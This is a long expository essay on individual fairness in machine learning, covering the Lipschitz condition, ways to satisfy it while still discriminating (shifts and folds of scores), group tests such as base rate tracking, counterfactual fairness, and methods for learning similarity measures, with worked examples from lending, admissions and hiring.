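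Xu and Strohmer set such rules aside because they are useless for prediction. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the most accurate predictions with statistical parity cannot also satisfy a Lipschitz condition unless the original predictions already had parity. This is because the most accurate way to equalise two groups' predictions gives different results to people who had the same original prediction but belong to different groups, which a Lipschitz condition forbids. A looser version of individual fairness, which tolerates small differences between identically qualified people, can sometimes be satisfied along with parity.

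There is also some evidence from real data. Wu, Blume and Yeung describe an experiment by Zhou on the Adult dataset, which records people's age, education and other attributes, including whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Zhou applied a method that alters data to bring groups closer to parity. Individual fairness fell more when the groups' features were further apart, especially when their averages differed and not just their spread.

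### Does the condition prevent redlining?

Dwork and colleagues list redlining among the practices their definition prevents, yet their loan example shows how a bank could cut off most of a protected group without violating it. The two claims are compatible because, for redlining, they assume a measure that neutralises features such as addresses. Dwork and colleagues offer the theorem as the way to tell which attributes a measure protects.

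Suppose 90 of the protected group's 100 members live in one district, along with 90 of the other 900 people. Incomes follow the same pattern in both groups and in every district. If the similarity measure compares only incomes, the Earthmover distance between the groups is 0, so no permitted rule can produce a gap in approval rates, even if the bank looks at addresses. If living in different districts adds 0.1 to the distance between two people, the largest possible gap is 8 points. If people in different districts count as completely dissimilar, the largest possible gap is 80 points, and the bank can refuse everyone in the district.

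Leaving addresses out of the measure does not always prevent redlining. If people in the district also earn less, a measure that counts only income will still place the groups far apart. The bank could then turn away most of the district by requiring a high income. The condition prevents redlining only if the measure places the groups close together.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, gives a reason to expect many similarity measures to contain proxies for the protected attribute. A natural way to build a measure is to use the features that best predict the outcome. If one group repays loans less often than the other, group membership will itself help to predict repayment, and so will many features that correlate with membership. A measure built from these features is therefore likely to count members of the group as different from everyone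 else, and the Lipschitz condition will then permit a rule that discriminates against them.

Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, likewise warn that individual fairness on its own may perpetuate social inequalities if the features or the similarity measure reflect past bias. In the extreme case, a measure that counts enough details makes every two people completely dissimilar, so any rule passes the test.

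### Treating everyone badly

A rule can also satisfy the condition by treating everyone equally badly. Fleisher imagines a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. All applicants get identical treatment, so the condition holds under every similarity measure. But applicants who could have succeeded at the college can reasonably complain that they were treated unfairly.

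Fleisher's second case is a system that estimates how likely people are to commit another crime and initially satisfies individual fairness. Its creators then raise everyone's risk score by the same large amount, for no reason. The differences between people's scores don't change, so the system still passes the test, although it now rates everyone as more dangerous. Fleisher's general recipe for such cases is to take a fair rule and make an arbitrary change that worsens the outcome equally for everyone.

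A defender of individual fairness could reply that these systems are unjust, or bad, but not unfair. Fleisher doubts that fairness and justice can be separated so easily, since John Rawls influentially explained justice as fairness. Many philosophers also hold that fair treatment must be justifiable to the person who receives it, and nobody could justify the blanket rejection to a capable applicant. Fleisher adds that if that applicant called the decision unfair, we would not feel the need to correct them. If the defence succeeded, individual fairness would matter less to anyone who wants ethical machine learning, because a plainly impermissible system could satisfy it.

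Some computer scientists support the defender's view. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, by Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, argues that notions of fairness should rest on comparisons. On this view, a college that rejects everyone makes a serious mistake about each capable applicant but doesn't treat any of them unfairly, because nobody else fared better. Fleisher's last reply holds even if this is the right use of "unfairly", because a regulator who checked only for individual fairness would still approve the system.

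### Shifting and folding the scores

Rejecting everyone does not single out a group, but *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) shows how to alter a fair set of scores so that the harm falls mainly on one group and the scores still satisfy the condition.

The method relies on changes that never move two scores further apart. If the original scores satisfy the condition, any two people's scores differ by no more than the distance between those people. Such a change keeps that difference the same or shrinks it, so the new scores also satisfy the condition, whichever similarity measure the regulator chose.

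The simplest change is Fleisher's uniform shift, which Räz combines with a cut-off. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores 60 or more, and the groups' scores are as follows.

| Score | Protected group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 10 | 450 |
| 60 to 69 | 60 | 90 |
| Below 60 | 30 | 360 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

At first, the employer interviews 70% of the protected group and 60% of everyone else. It then lowers every score by ten points, which leaves the gap between any two people's scores unchanged, but keeps the cut-off at 60. Everyone who had between 60 and 69 points loses the interview. The interview rate falls to 10% in the protected group and 50% among everyone else.

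Räz applies the condition to the scores, not to the final decisions. A fixed cut-off would break the condition for decisions, but the employer could use a random one and still apply the shift. Suppose the cut-off is drawn at random from between 50 and 70. An applicant with 65 points has a 75% chance of an interview before the shift and a 25% chance afterwards. The shift makes no difference to applicants with 85 points, who are certain of an interview, or to those with 40, who have no chance. It hurts applicants with middling scores, and most of the protected group has such scores. The theorem does apply to these final chances, so the gap cannot exceed the Earthmover distance between the groups.

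A fold is more devious, because it puts weaker candidates ahead of stronger ones. Räz's folding map leaves scores below a point a unchanged, reverses the scores between a and b, and lowers all scores above b by twice the distance from a to b:

- if x < a, the new score is x;
- if a ≤ x ≤ b, the new score is 2a − x;
- if x > b, the new score is x − 2(b − a).

A fold from 60 to 70 changes a score of 61 to 59, 69 to 51, and 80 to 60. Each one-point increase in the original score moves the new score up or down by one point, so two people who started eight points apart end up at most eight points apart.

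Suppose five members of the protected group and five other people apply for jobs. The employer first uses a cut-off score of 66, then folds the scores from 60 to 70 and lowers the cut-off to 56.

| Group | Original score | Hired at 66? | Folded score | Hired at 56? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 69 | yes | 51 | no |
| Protected | 67 | yes | 53 | no |
| Protected | 65 | no | 55 | no |
| Protected | 63 | no | 57 | yes |
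| Protected | 61 | no | 59 | yes |
| Other | 90 | yes | 70 | yes |
| Other | 80 | yes | 60 | yes |
| Other | 54 | no | 54 | no |
| Other | 50 | no | 50 | no |
| Other | 40 | no | 40 | no |

The employer hires two people from each group both before and after the fold. Afterward, though, it hires the two best from outside the protected group and the two weakest from within it. This is the self-fulfilling prophecy, which the Lipschitz condition was supposed to prevent.

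The fold harms only the protected group because all of that group's scores, and nobody else's, lie between 60 and 70. Anyone else with 69 points would also have dropped to 51. Räz stresses that this limits all such manipulations. If the two groups had the same pattern of scores, a shift or a fold would hurt both equally, and an employer would have no reason to use one unless they cared much more about harming one group than about keeping good candidates from the other.

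Räz also describes a local contraction, which gives everyone in an interval the same score. For example, the employer could set all scores between 60 and 70 to 65, add five points to those below 60 and subtract five from those above 70. The protected group's best candidates would then get the same score as its weakest, while candidates outside that range would keep their order.

Räz considers a possible safeguard: requiring the new scores to preserve the order of the old ones. This would rule out folds, since a person with 69 points could not fall behind a person with 61, but it would still allow the uniform shift, which keeps everyone in the same order.

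### Which manipulations would a group test catch?

Räz notes that a test of statistical parity could detect some of these manipulations. It would detect the shift, which changed interview rates from 70% and 60% to 10% and 50%, but not the fold, because the employer hired 40% of each group both before and after it.

Eva proposes replacing the Lipschitz condition with a different group test, called base rate tracking. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the trait that the score predicts, such as the share who would repay a loan. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The difference in scores therefore can't be greater than the difference in base rates. Eva points out that this limit is the Lipschitz condition applied to groups, with their similarity measured by base rates.

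The requirement also forbids a difference in scores that is too small, which the Lipschitz condition does not. Eva argues that if women reoffended much less often than men, it would be unfair to predict that both reoffend at similar rates.

In the loan example, each person's score is their chance of approval. The average score is 0.18 in the protected group and 0.82 among everyone else, a difference of 0.64. If 50% of the low-credit cluster and 90% of the high-credit cluster would repay, the base rates (the share of each group that would repay) are 0.54 and 0.86, a difference of 0.32. The bank's rule fails the test because the difference in scores is twice the difference in base rates. If only 10% of the low-credit cluster would repay, the base rates would also differ by 0.64, and the same rule would pass.

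The next table compares three group tests on the cases above. For the shift, we assume that the original scores tracked the base rates and that everyone with 60 or more points would do the job well. For the fold, we assume that everyone who originally scored at least 66 would do the job well.

| Case | Statistical parity | Equal error rates | Base rate tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans for 10% of the low-credit cluster and 90% of the high-credit one | fails | fails | fails if 50% and 90% would repay |
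| Rejecting everyone | passes | passes | fails only if the base rates differ |
| Lowering all scores by ten points | fails | fails | passes |
| Folding the scores from 60 to 70 | passes | fails | nearly passes |

Base rate tracking doesn't detect the shift because both groups' averages fall by the same amount. It barely detects the fold either. Both groups have a base rate of 40%, so their average scores should be equal, and the fold brings them closer together, from 65 and 62.8 to 55 and 54.8. The fold clearly violates equal error rates, though, because the employer turns away both good candidates in the protected group and neither of those in the other group.

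None of the three tests would reliably detect Fleisher's uniform increase in risk scores, which leaves the difference between the groups' averages unchanged. Comparing the scores with how many people reoffended would detect it. If far fewer than 70% of people with a 70% risk score reoffend, the scores are too high.

Eva accepts that base rate tracking misses swaps within a group. If a system exchanges the scores of a strong and a weak candidate in the protected group, the group's average stays the same. Eva replies that this wrongs the strong candidate and not necessarily the group, and that other group tests would detect many such swaps. The second claim seems right, as the fold shows. But a single swap among thousands of applicants would hardly change any group's error rate, whereas the Lipschitz condition would forbid it if the measure placed the strong candidate close to others who did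 well.

Eva's main argument for using base rates is that nobody has a principled way to measure how similar individuals are, while the similarity of two groups can be measured by counting. But if police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, arrest records will exaggerate that group's base rate of crime, and a system that exaggerates the group's risk to the same degree will pass the test. Even accurate base rates may reflect past discrimination. Eva sets aside whether it is fair for predictions to reproduce such differences, but notes that one could accept a prediction as fair and still favour the disadvantaged group when making the decision.

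Fleisher would routinely use individual and group tests together. If a system satisfied individual fairness, that would be some evidence that it is fair, but an unexpected gap between groups could override that evidence.

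## Which differences between people may a fair rule count?

In the loan example, the bank lends to 18% of the protected group and 82% of everyone else, because most of the group has low credit scores. Whether that is unfair depends on why the scores are low. If members of the group have more often failed to repay, the bank has a good reason to use the scores. If lenders have long refused them the small loans that other people use to build a credit record, the scores mostly reflect those refusals. The Lipschitz condition cannot distinguish the two cases, because the scores, the rule and the lending gap are the same in both.

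### The traits that matter and the traits one can observe

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the traits a decision is about from the traits that a decision-maker can observe. A college might want students with grit, which roughly means passion, perseverance and resilience in pursuit of a goal. Nobody can observe grit directly, so the college has to use a substitute, such as a questionnaire. In their terms, grit belongs to the construct space and the questionnaire score to the observed space. They give several other pairs:

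| Decision | Trait it is about | Observable substitute |
|---|---|---|
| College admission | Intelligence | IQ score |
| College admission | Success in high school | Grade average |
| Parole | Propensity to commit crime | Family history of crime |
| Parole | Aversion to risk | Age |
| Hiring | Knowledge of the job | Years of experience |

Some of these substitutes look much worse than others. Years of experience are usually related to how well someone knows a job, but a prisoner whose brothers have convictions may have no inclination to commit crimes.

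A similarity measure can compare only recorded information, so anyone who chooses one has to assume something about how accurately the records describe people.

### "What you see is what you get"

One possible assumption, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", is that the records are accurate. This means that the distance between any two people hardly changes, say by 0.01 at most, when we compare their observed traits instead of their true ones.

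Suppose two applicants' true abilities are 0.05 apart. Their test scores are then at most 0.06 apart, so a rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on test scores gives them chances of admission within six percentage points of each other. On this view, treating people with similar scores alike is nearly the same as treating people with similar abilities alike.

A person can defend the view without claiming that schools are equally good or that low scores are anyone's fault. Suppose a test shows who can follow a first-year engineering course. A student whose school never taught calculus may be as talented as anyone else, but still won't understand the lectures. If admitted, that student could lose a year and a lot of money, and would take a place from someone who was ready. Likewise, a borrower who defaults usually ends up worse off than one who never got the loan.

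Random errors don't refute the view either. Some applicants have a headache on the day of the test and others make lucky guesses, but this happens in every group. The serious problem is what Friedler and colleagues call structural bias, in which measurement distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. They cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for Black test-takers, which casts doubt on whether the scores validly measure those students' ability.

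### "We're all equal"

The rival assumption, which Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal", is that all groups have nearly the same distribution of true traits. If those traits could be measured, the Earthmover distance between the groups would be close to 0. If two groups are equally able but one scores 100 points lower on average, something has distorted the scores. A college that treats people with equal scores alike will carry that distortion into its decisions.

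The view has a factual reading and a moral one. On the factual reading, the groups are equally able and the test understates one group's ability. On the moral reading, the groups may differ by the time their members apply, but the college should decide as if they did not, because the differences arise for reasons outside the members' control, such as the quality of the local school. Evidence that the test is accurate would refute the factual reading but not the moral one.

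The moral reading draws on theories that Tang and colleagues call responsibility-sensitive egalitarianism. These theories start from equal shares and allow unequal ones only when they result from choices people are responsible for. One student's low score may be due to laziness. But if a whole group studies less on average, that difference needs an explanation, and the most likely one is the circumstances its members share.

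Friedler and colleagues borrow the idea that the disagreement is partly about timing from John Roemer, a theorist of equal opportunity. Society might level the playing field up to a certain age and hold people responsible for their own efforts afterwards. A college will assume that the groups are equal if it sees admission as part of the levelling, but it may take the scores at face value if it sees admission as a reward for achievement. Hardly anyone would assume that the groups are equal when grading the final examination for surgeons.

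Suppose the protected group averages 55 points on a test and everyone else averages 65. The next table shows how far the college would misjudge the protected group's average if it used the raw scores, and if it raised the group's scores until the averages were equal.

| True averages (protected group / others) | Using raw scores | Equalising the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 55 / 65 | correct | 10 points too high |
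| 60 / 65 | 5 points too low | 5 points too high |
| 65 / 65 | 10 points too low | correct |
| 70 / 65 | 15 points too low | 5 points too low |

The first row fits "what you see is what you get" and the third fits "we're all equal". Friedler and colleagues conclude that a college must choose the method that matches its assumption, because each method is unfair if the other assumption is true. They also consider cases like the second row, where the groups really differ but the test exaggerates the difference, so both methods go wrong. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) mentions the possibility in the last row, where the lower-scoring group is actually more able.

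The college sees the same scores in all four rows, so it cannot tell from the scores which row it is in. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes the same difficulty with biased arrest records. If two groups reoffend equally often, longer sentences for the group that police arrest more often would be hard to justify. But an analyst who has only the arrest records must assume something about the true rates of reoffending.

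### Two admissions systems

Even a perfect measurement would not settle which differences may count. Fleisher shows this with two imaginary universities. Both want students who will graduate, earn high grades and find jobs, and both use a system that imitates the admissions committee's past decisions.

At the first university, the committee preferred white applicants, so the system admits them more often than Black applicants with equally good applications. The system predicts success very accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. At the second university, which practises affirmative action, the committee added points to Black applicants' SAT scores because the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to test preparation.

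Both systems can satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Suppose the first gives a white applicant with 1,400 points an 80% chance of admission and a Black applicant with the same score a 50% chance. It passes if the similarity measure counts race as a predictor of success and places the two applicants 0.3 apart. Suppose the second gives an 80% chance to both a white applicant with 1,400 points and a Black applicant with 1,250. It passes if the measure adds 150 points to the Black applicant's score, which puts the two at distance 0. Both systems would fail if the measure compared raw scores, because each treats Black and white applicants with 1,400 points differently.

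Fleisher expects even opponents of affirmative action to agree that the second system is better than the first, but the idea of similarity doesn't explain why. Anyone who prefers the second measure must already have judged that it is fair to use race to offset a disadvantage and unfair to use it to predict the effects of racism. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot be the definition of fairness, because nobody can choose the similarity measure without first deciding what is fair.

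### Is the requirement empty?

This is a new form of the old complaint that "treat like cases alike" is empty. Fleisher traces the complaint in modern ethics to the philosopher William Frankena in 1966, and also cites a version by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Schauer's version is about courts, where judges can agree that the same issues deserve the same verdict, but most disputes are about whether two cases are the same. Binns adds that two people from different protected groups count as similar only if we leave out their protected attributes, and the maxim gives no reason to leave out those attributes and not others.

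Fleisher argues that similar treatment is at best a necessary condition of fairness, and necessary conditions can be uninformative. For example, everyone a college admits was born on Earth, but knowing this doesn't help an applicant guess who will get in.

Fleisher sees promise in the reply that a similarity measure is still a useful way to collect moral judgments and apply them consistently. Suppose the second university publishes its adjusted measure but then gives the Black applicant with 1,250 points only a 50% chance. Anyone can now use the Lipschitz condition to show that the university has broken its own standard, even though the condition did not supply that standard.

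How much unfairness the condition can detect depends on how many details the measure counts. Räz proves that in one extreme case it detects none. Suppose the data include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint, a face photograph or a complete DNA sequence, and the measure is discrete, meaning the distance is 0 between people with identical data and 1 between all others. Then any two people are at distance 1. Since the difference in their treatment can never exceed 1, every rule satisfies the condition, even one that admits only the dean's friends.

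At the opposite extreme, a measure that sets every distance to 0 requires the college to treat everyone the same. Räz argues that realistic measures can come close to the permissive extreme if they weight features that distinguish individuals.

Räz illustrates this with a weaker requirement, which demands the same treatment only for people with exactly the same true chance of, say, repaying a loan. If a bank knows only whether applicants earn more or less than $50,000, it sorts them into two large classes and must treat everyone in a class alike. If it knows every purchase they have made, one applicant's chance may be 83.1% and another's 83.2%. Hardly any two applicants then have exactly the same chance, so the requirement protects almost nobody.

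### Values without a common scale

People who agree on which traits matter may still be unable to combine them into a single distance between people. Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. In Fleisher's example, an admissions committee cares about academic success, intellectual achievement, community and diversity. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and both scored 1,300 on the SAT, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the committee can't decide between them.

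Claire then retakes the test and scores 1,320. If the two applicants had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should now make Claire the committee's choice. Yet it seems reasonable for the committee to remain undecided, even though everyone agrees that Claire's new application is better than her old one.

Fleisher argues that no similarity measure can represent this. Let Alice be the ideal student, and write C for Claire's old application and C+ for her new one. The committee's judgments seem to require that

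- d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, C), because it could not choose between them at first;
- d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, C+), because it still cannot;
- d(Alice, C+) < d(Alice, C), because the new application is better.

The first two lines imply that Claire's distance from Alice is the same before and after the retake, which contradicts the third. Philosophers disagree about how to describe such choices. Ruth Chang holds that two options can be "on a par", a relation distinct from being equally good, while John Broome thinks "better" is vague. Fleisher's argument works on either account.

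One alternative is to rank applicants without numbers and leave some pairs unranked. But a ranking doesn't show how large the differences between applicants are, so it would put much looser limits on how the college treats them. Group tests avoid the problem because they only require counting outcomes in each group.

The argument still does not rule out a rough measure, because the Lipschitz condition never requires a college to prefer one applicant to another. A regulator could set Alice's distance from Bridget at 0.30, from Claire's old application at 0.30 and from Claire's new one at 0.29, and the committee could still give them all the same chance of admission. But the regulator would have chosen those numbers for convenience, not to reflect the committee's view of Bridget and Claire, and an applicant who lost out could reasonably ask why the limit was not slightly tighter.

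### Tracing the causes of a difference

Some computer scientists try to settle which differences may count by asking what caused them. In 2017 Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x in group a, and for every other group a′,

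P(Ŷ = y if A were a | x, a) = P(Ŷ = y if A were a′ | x, a)

for every possible value y. Changing the group also changes whatever depends on it, such as the person's school or neighbourhood, while everything else about the person stays fixed.

Their simplest example concerns car insurance. Members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars, and so are aggressive drivers of any race. Aggressive driving causes accidents, but the group is no more aggressive than anyone else. An arrow in the following diagram means "influences":

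group (A) → preference for red cars (X) ← aggressiveness (U) → cost of accidents (Y)

The insurer knows A and X but can't observe U. To add some numbers, let A be +1 for members of the group and −1 for everyone else, with equally many people in each. Let U have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that

- X = A + U;
- Y = $100 × U, measured from the average driver's cost.

If the insurer ignores race and predicts cost from X alone, its best linear prediction is $50 × X, because only half of the variation in X comes from aggressiveness. Dana belongs to the group and has X = 1, so Dana's aggressiveness is U = 1 − 1 = 0. To check whether the prediction is fair, we change A to −1 and keep U the same, which makes X = −1. The insurer would charge Dana $50 more than average in the actual case and $50 less than average in the imagined one. It therefore charges Dana $100 more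 because of race, even though its prediction doesn't use race.

If the insurer uses both variables, its best prediction is $100 × (X − A), which equals $100 × U. Dana now pays the average in both worlds. For individual fairness, the right measure compares drivers by aggressiveness and ignores the colour of their cars.

Counterfactual fairness can also forbid an accurate prediction. Suppose red cars have more powerful engines and cause some accidents themselves, so that Y = $100 × U + $20 × X. Dana's true expected cost is now $20 above average, but it would be $20 below average had Dana belonged to the other group. The insurer may not charge for that $40 difference, even though it is real. The definition therefore fits the moral reading of "we're all equal", since it treats any disadvantage that comes from group membership as one that should not count.

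Kusner and colleagues used the method to predict first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They believed that race and sex had biased the students' earlier grades, entrance test scores and law school grades, so they could not use any of these unadjusted. In one version, they estimated each student's earlier grades and test score from race and sex, then used only how far the actual results were above or below those estimates. The typical error was 0.918, about 5% higher than the 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex.

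When the insurer or law school can work out the hidden traits exactly, as in these two cases, counterfactual fairness also produces statistical parity. Kusner and colleagues concede that a bank may find it unfair to be made to lend at rates that don't match businesses' chances of success. But they suggest that if lenders treated women fairly, more women's businesses would succeed, which could gradually weaken the prejudice against them.

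### Which causes are acceptable?

Many people would accept some of the ways a protected attribute influences an outcome. In a famous case from the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, but women had applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for choice of department, women did slightly better than men.

In a simplified version, one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the easier department, and the rest apply to the other, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. Whether that 24-percentage-point gap is a fault depends on how one views the choice of department. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature "resolving" if the protected attribute influences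 it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. Women's choice of department resolves the gap if they freely preferred the competitive one, but not if teachers had steered them away from the easier one.

They contrast resolving features with proxies, which they define as features that the protected attribute influences and that should not affect the decision, such as an applicant's name. A sceptic objects to every route from the protected attribute to the decision unless it passes through a resolving feature, while someone with what they call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every route unless it passes through a proxy. The two therefore disagree about features that nobody has labelled as either. If women on average live further from a factory than men do, the sceptic would forbid the factory to consider commuting distance when hiring, and the benevolent observer would allow it.

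Statistics alone can't settle such disputes. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal diagrams can produce exactly the same data even though only one contains unresolved discrimination. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) therefore treats the need for a valid diagram as the main limit on using the test in practice. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, since infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and even experiments on every variable could not in general show which set is true.

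A causal diagram makes a disagreement easier to locate. Two people who argue about Berkeley can point to the arrow from sex to department and debate whether it represents free choice. But someone still has to judge whether that influence is acceptable, as with Fleisher's two universities.

### Could the same person have had a different race?

The main objection to counterfactual fairness is that it may not make sense to imagine the same person with a different race. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue that the method can require an incoherent theory of race. Race affects where people grow up, whom they know and how strangers treat them, whereas in the insurance diagram it influences only the colour of a car. If race consists partly of such facts, we cannot change a person's race and keep everything else about them the same.

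The objection also matters in practice, because the answer depends on which imagined world one chooses. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000 a year and cannot get a mortgage, but would get one if she earned $60,000. If she were not Latina but had the same job and salary, she may still be refused. If, instead, her parents and grandparents had never faced discrimination, she might earn $60,000 and get the loan. Kasirzadeh and Smart say that the idea of a "similar" world is too vague to determine which answer is right. So anyone who uses the causal approach to decide which differences between people matter must also decide which differences between worlds matter.

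Kusner and colleagues reply that it would be counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "a different race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For instance, researchers can change how employers perceive an applicant's race by sending them identical job applications under different names. This reply works well for discrimination by the employer who reads the application, but less well for differences that built up over a lifetime, which are the ones that make a similarity measure controversial.

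Kilbertus and colleagues avoid the difficulty by imagining changes to proxies, such as a name or the language an applicant speaks at home. Their test requires that changing a proxy would not change the distribution of decisions. Suppose past employers passed over applicants with foreign names, leaving them with one year less work experience as a result. A hiring model that gives five points for each year must then add five points for a foreign name to cancel the effect. Everyone can understand what it means to change a name, but the test protects people only against the effects of the listed proxies.

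### Do individual and group fairness really conflict?

If every similarity measure contains a moral judgment, the choice between individual and group fairness may matter less than it seems. Binns argues that both can express the same moral concerns, and that the conflict between them comes from unstated assumptions. The important assumption concerns whether a gap between groups results from personal choices or unjust social structures. Either answer leads to an individual test and a matching group test.

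| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual test | Group test |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare raw scores | Equal calibration: a given score means the same chance of success in every group |
| Unjust structures | Adjust scores by group, then compare | Statistical parity |

Suppose a college concludes that hardship lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. It can adopt statistical parity, or it can treat a member of that group who scored 1,500 as similar to someone outside the group who scored 1,600. If the group's scores have the same distribution as everyone else's, shifted down by 100 points, this adjustment reduces the Earthmover distance between the groups to 0, so every rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition also satisfies statistical parity.

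Applicants may still object that the college passed them over for someone with a lower score. Binns answers that they would have the same complaint under the adjusted individual test. They have no separate complaint about individual fairness unless they dispute that hardship lowered the other group's scores.

Individual and group fairness can share a moral basis, but they do not offer the same protection. For instance, statistical parity does not detect the folded scores in Räz's hiring example, but the Lipschitz condition could if it applied to the final decisions and used a suitable measure.

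Binns also argues that individual fairness does not treat people as individuals in any deep sense. Lawyers and philosophers sometimes demand individualised justice, in which a judge considers each case on its own merits without generalising from similar ones. A model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition still gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features, based on what happened to earlier people who shared them. Binns therefore considers individual fairness a special case of group fairness, with very small groups.

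Räz replies that the groups can shrink to a single person. If the data identify everyone uniquely and the measure is discrete, individual fairness permits a different decision for each applicant based on what sets that applicant apart, and so becomes a kind of individualised justice. This is correct as a point about the formula, but the same measure also permits a decision-maker to ignore an applicant's circumstances altogether, whereas individualised justice requires someone to consider them. A model must also still generalise, even when the data identify everyone uniquely. A bank that has every applicant's fingerprints must still use other borrowers' behaviour to predict whether an applicant will repay.

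## Can the right similarity measure be found?

A defender of individual fairness can blame the loan gap on the similarity measure. The bank is allowed to turn away most of the protected group only because the measure puts people with low and high credit scores at distance 1. A regulator could reduce that distance to match the difference between the clusters' repayment rates, which would also shrink the largest permitted gap. Räz's fingerprint example also relies on a measure that no sensible regulator would choose.

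*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a review of the field, observed that defining a better similarity measure would itself seem to require solving a hard problem in fairness, and doubted whether individual fairness could be made practical. Researchers have since tried collecting judgments about particular people and having a computer work out the measure from them, rather than writing a formula by hand.

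### Questions for a trusted judge

People can often recognise that two cases are alike without being able to explain why. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, therefore puts questions to an "arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The easy questions ask whether Ann is more like Bob or more like Carl. The hard ones ask for a number, such as how far Ann is from Bob on a scale from 0 to 1. Few people are used to giving such numbers, let alone keeping hundreds of them consistent, so Ilvento's procedure needs only a few:

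1. Choose one person, say Ann, as a reference point.
2. Use easy questions to sort everyone else by their distance from Ann.
3. Ask for the distances of the first and last people in the list. If these differ by more than a small tolerance, split the list in half and repeat the step for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that stretch the same distance from Ann.
4. Take the distance between any two people to be the difference between their distances from Ann.

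If Bob is 0.3 from Ann and Carl is 0.5 from Ann, the procedure estimates that Bob and Carl are 0.2 apart. By the triangle inequality, the arbiter's own distance between them must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so the estimate is never too high by more than the tolerance. Underestimates are safe because the Lipschitz condition sets only upper limits on differences in treatment. However, two very different people who are equally far from Ann get an estimated distance of 0, and the bank must then treat them alike. Ilvento addresses this by repeating the procedure with several reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair.

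A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs. Sorting the applicants by their distance from one reference person takes roughly 10,000 easy questions and far fewer hard ones. A model then learns from the sorted sample to predict how far new applicants are from that person.

Whether this brings the groups closer depends entirely on the arbiter. The estimated distances hardly ever exceed the arbiter's, so the permitted group gap can't grow by more than the tolerance. But if the arbiter puts the two credit clusters at distance 1, every choice of reference person reproduces that distance, and the bank may still open a gap of 80 points. Ilvento's main results also assume that there is one arbiter or that all arbiters agree, and that nobody changes their mind. A relaxed version tolerates small errors and lets the arbiter say that a comparison is too close to call.

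### Differences that should not count

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) starts from groups of examples that deserve the same treatment. Differences within such a group should be irrelevant to the decision, so the paper's first method finds the main directions in which group members differ and removes them from the similarity measure.

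For example, a college might record applicants' SAT scores and hours of private tutoring, and ask experts for pairs of equally strong applicants. In every pair they name, one applicant has 100 more points and 20 more hours of tutoring than the other. The method would then ignore differences of five points per hour of tutoring, so an applicant with 1,300 points and no tutoring would be at distance 0 from one with 1,400 points and 20 hours. If the protected group scored lower only because its members had less tutoring, the Earthmover distance between the groups would fall to 0. But if the experts' pairs also differed in ability, the method would start to ignore ability too.

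Mukherjee and colleagues' second method needs only yes-or-no judgments on whether two people are comparable. They assume that a judge always says yes when the distance between two people is 0 and says yes less often as the distance grows, then find the measure that makes the actual answers most likely. They recommend this method when the judgments are noisy or people disagree about who is comparable.

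Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. In ordinary embeddings, European-American names are more closely associated with pleasant words than African-American names are. The researchers took 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as a group that software should treat alike, for instance when it screens job applications. After they removed 50 directions in which the names varied, the association was no longer statistically significant in any of three tests. However, words for men remained closer to mathematics and words for women closer to the arts, evidently because this bias lay partly outside the directions learned from names.

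A learned measure can also guide training. Mukherjee and colleagues combine theirs with SenSR, a method Yurochkin and others developed to make models insensitive to chosen directions. During training, an algorithm looks for changes to the examples that are small under the measure but make the model's errors much worse. The model then learns to perform well on the altered examples. In the college's case, the algorithm could turn the applicant with 1,300 points and no tutoring into one with 1,400 points and 20 hours of tutoring. A model that gave the two applicants different predictions would be wrong about one of them, so it would learn to make the same prediction for both.

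On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the gaps between groups did narrow. The gaps in the table are differences in true positive rate, the share of a class's members that a model identifies correctly. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to high and low earners.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Gap between women and men | Gap between races |
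|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 0.179 | 0.089 |
| SenSR with an earlier measure | 78.9% | 0.068 | 0.055 |
| SenSR with the learned measure | 79.4% | 0.065 | 0.044 |

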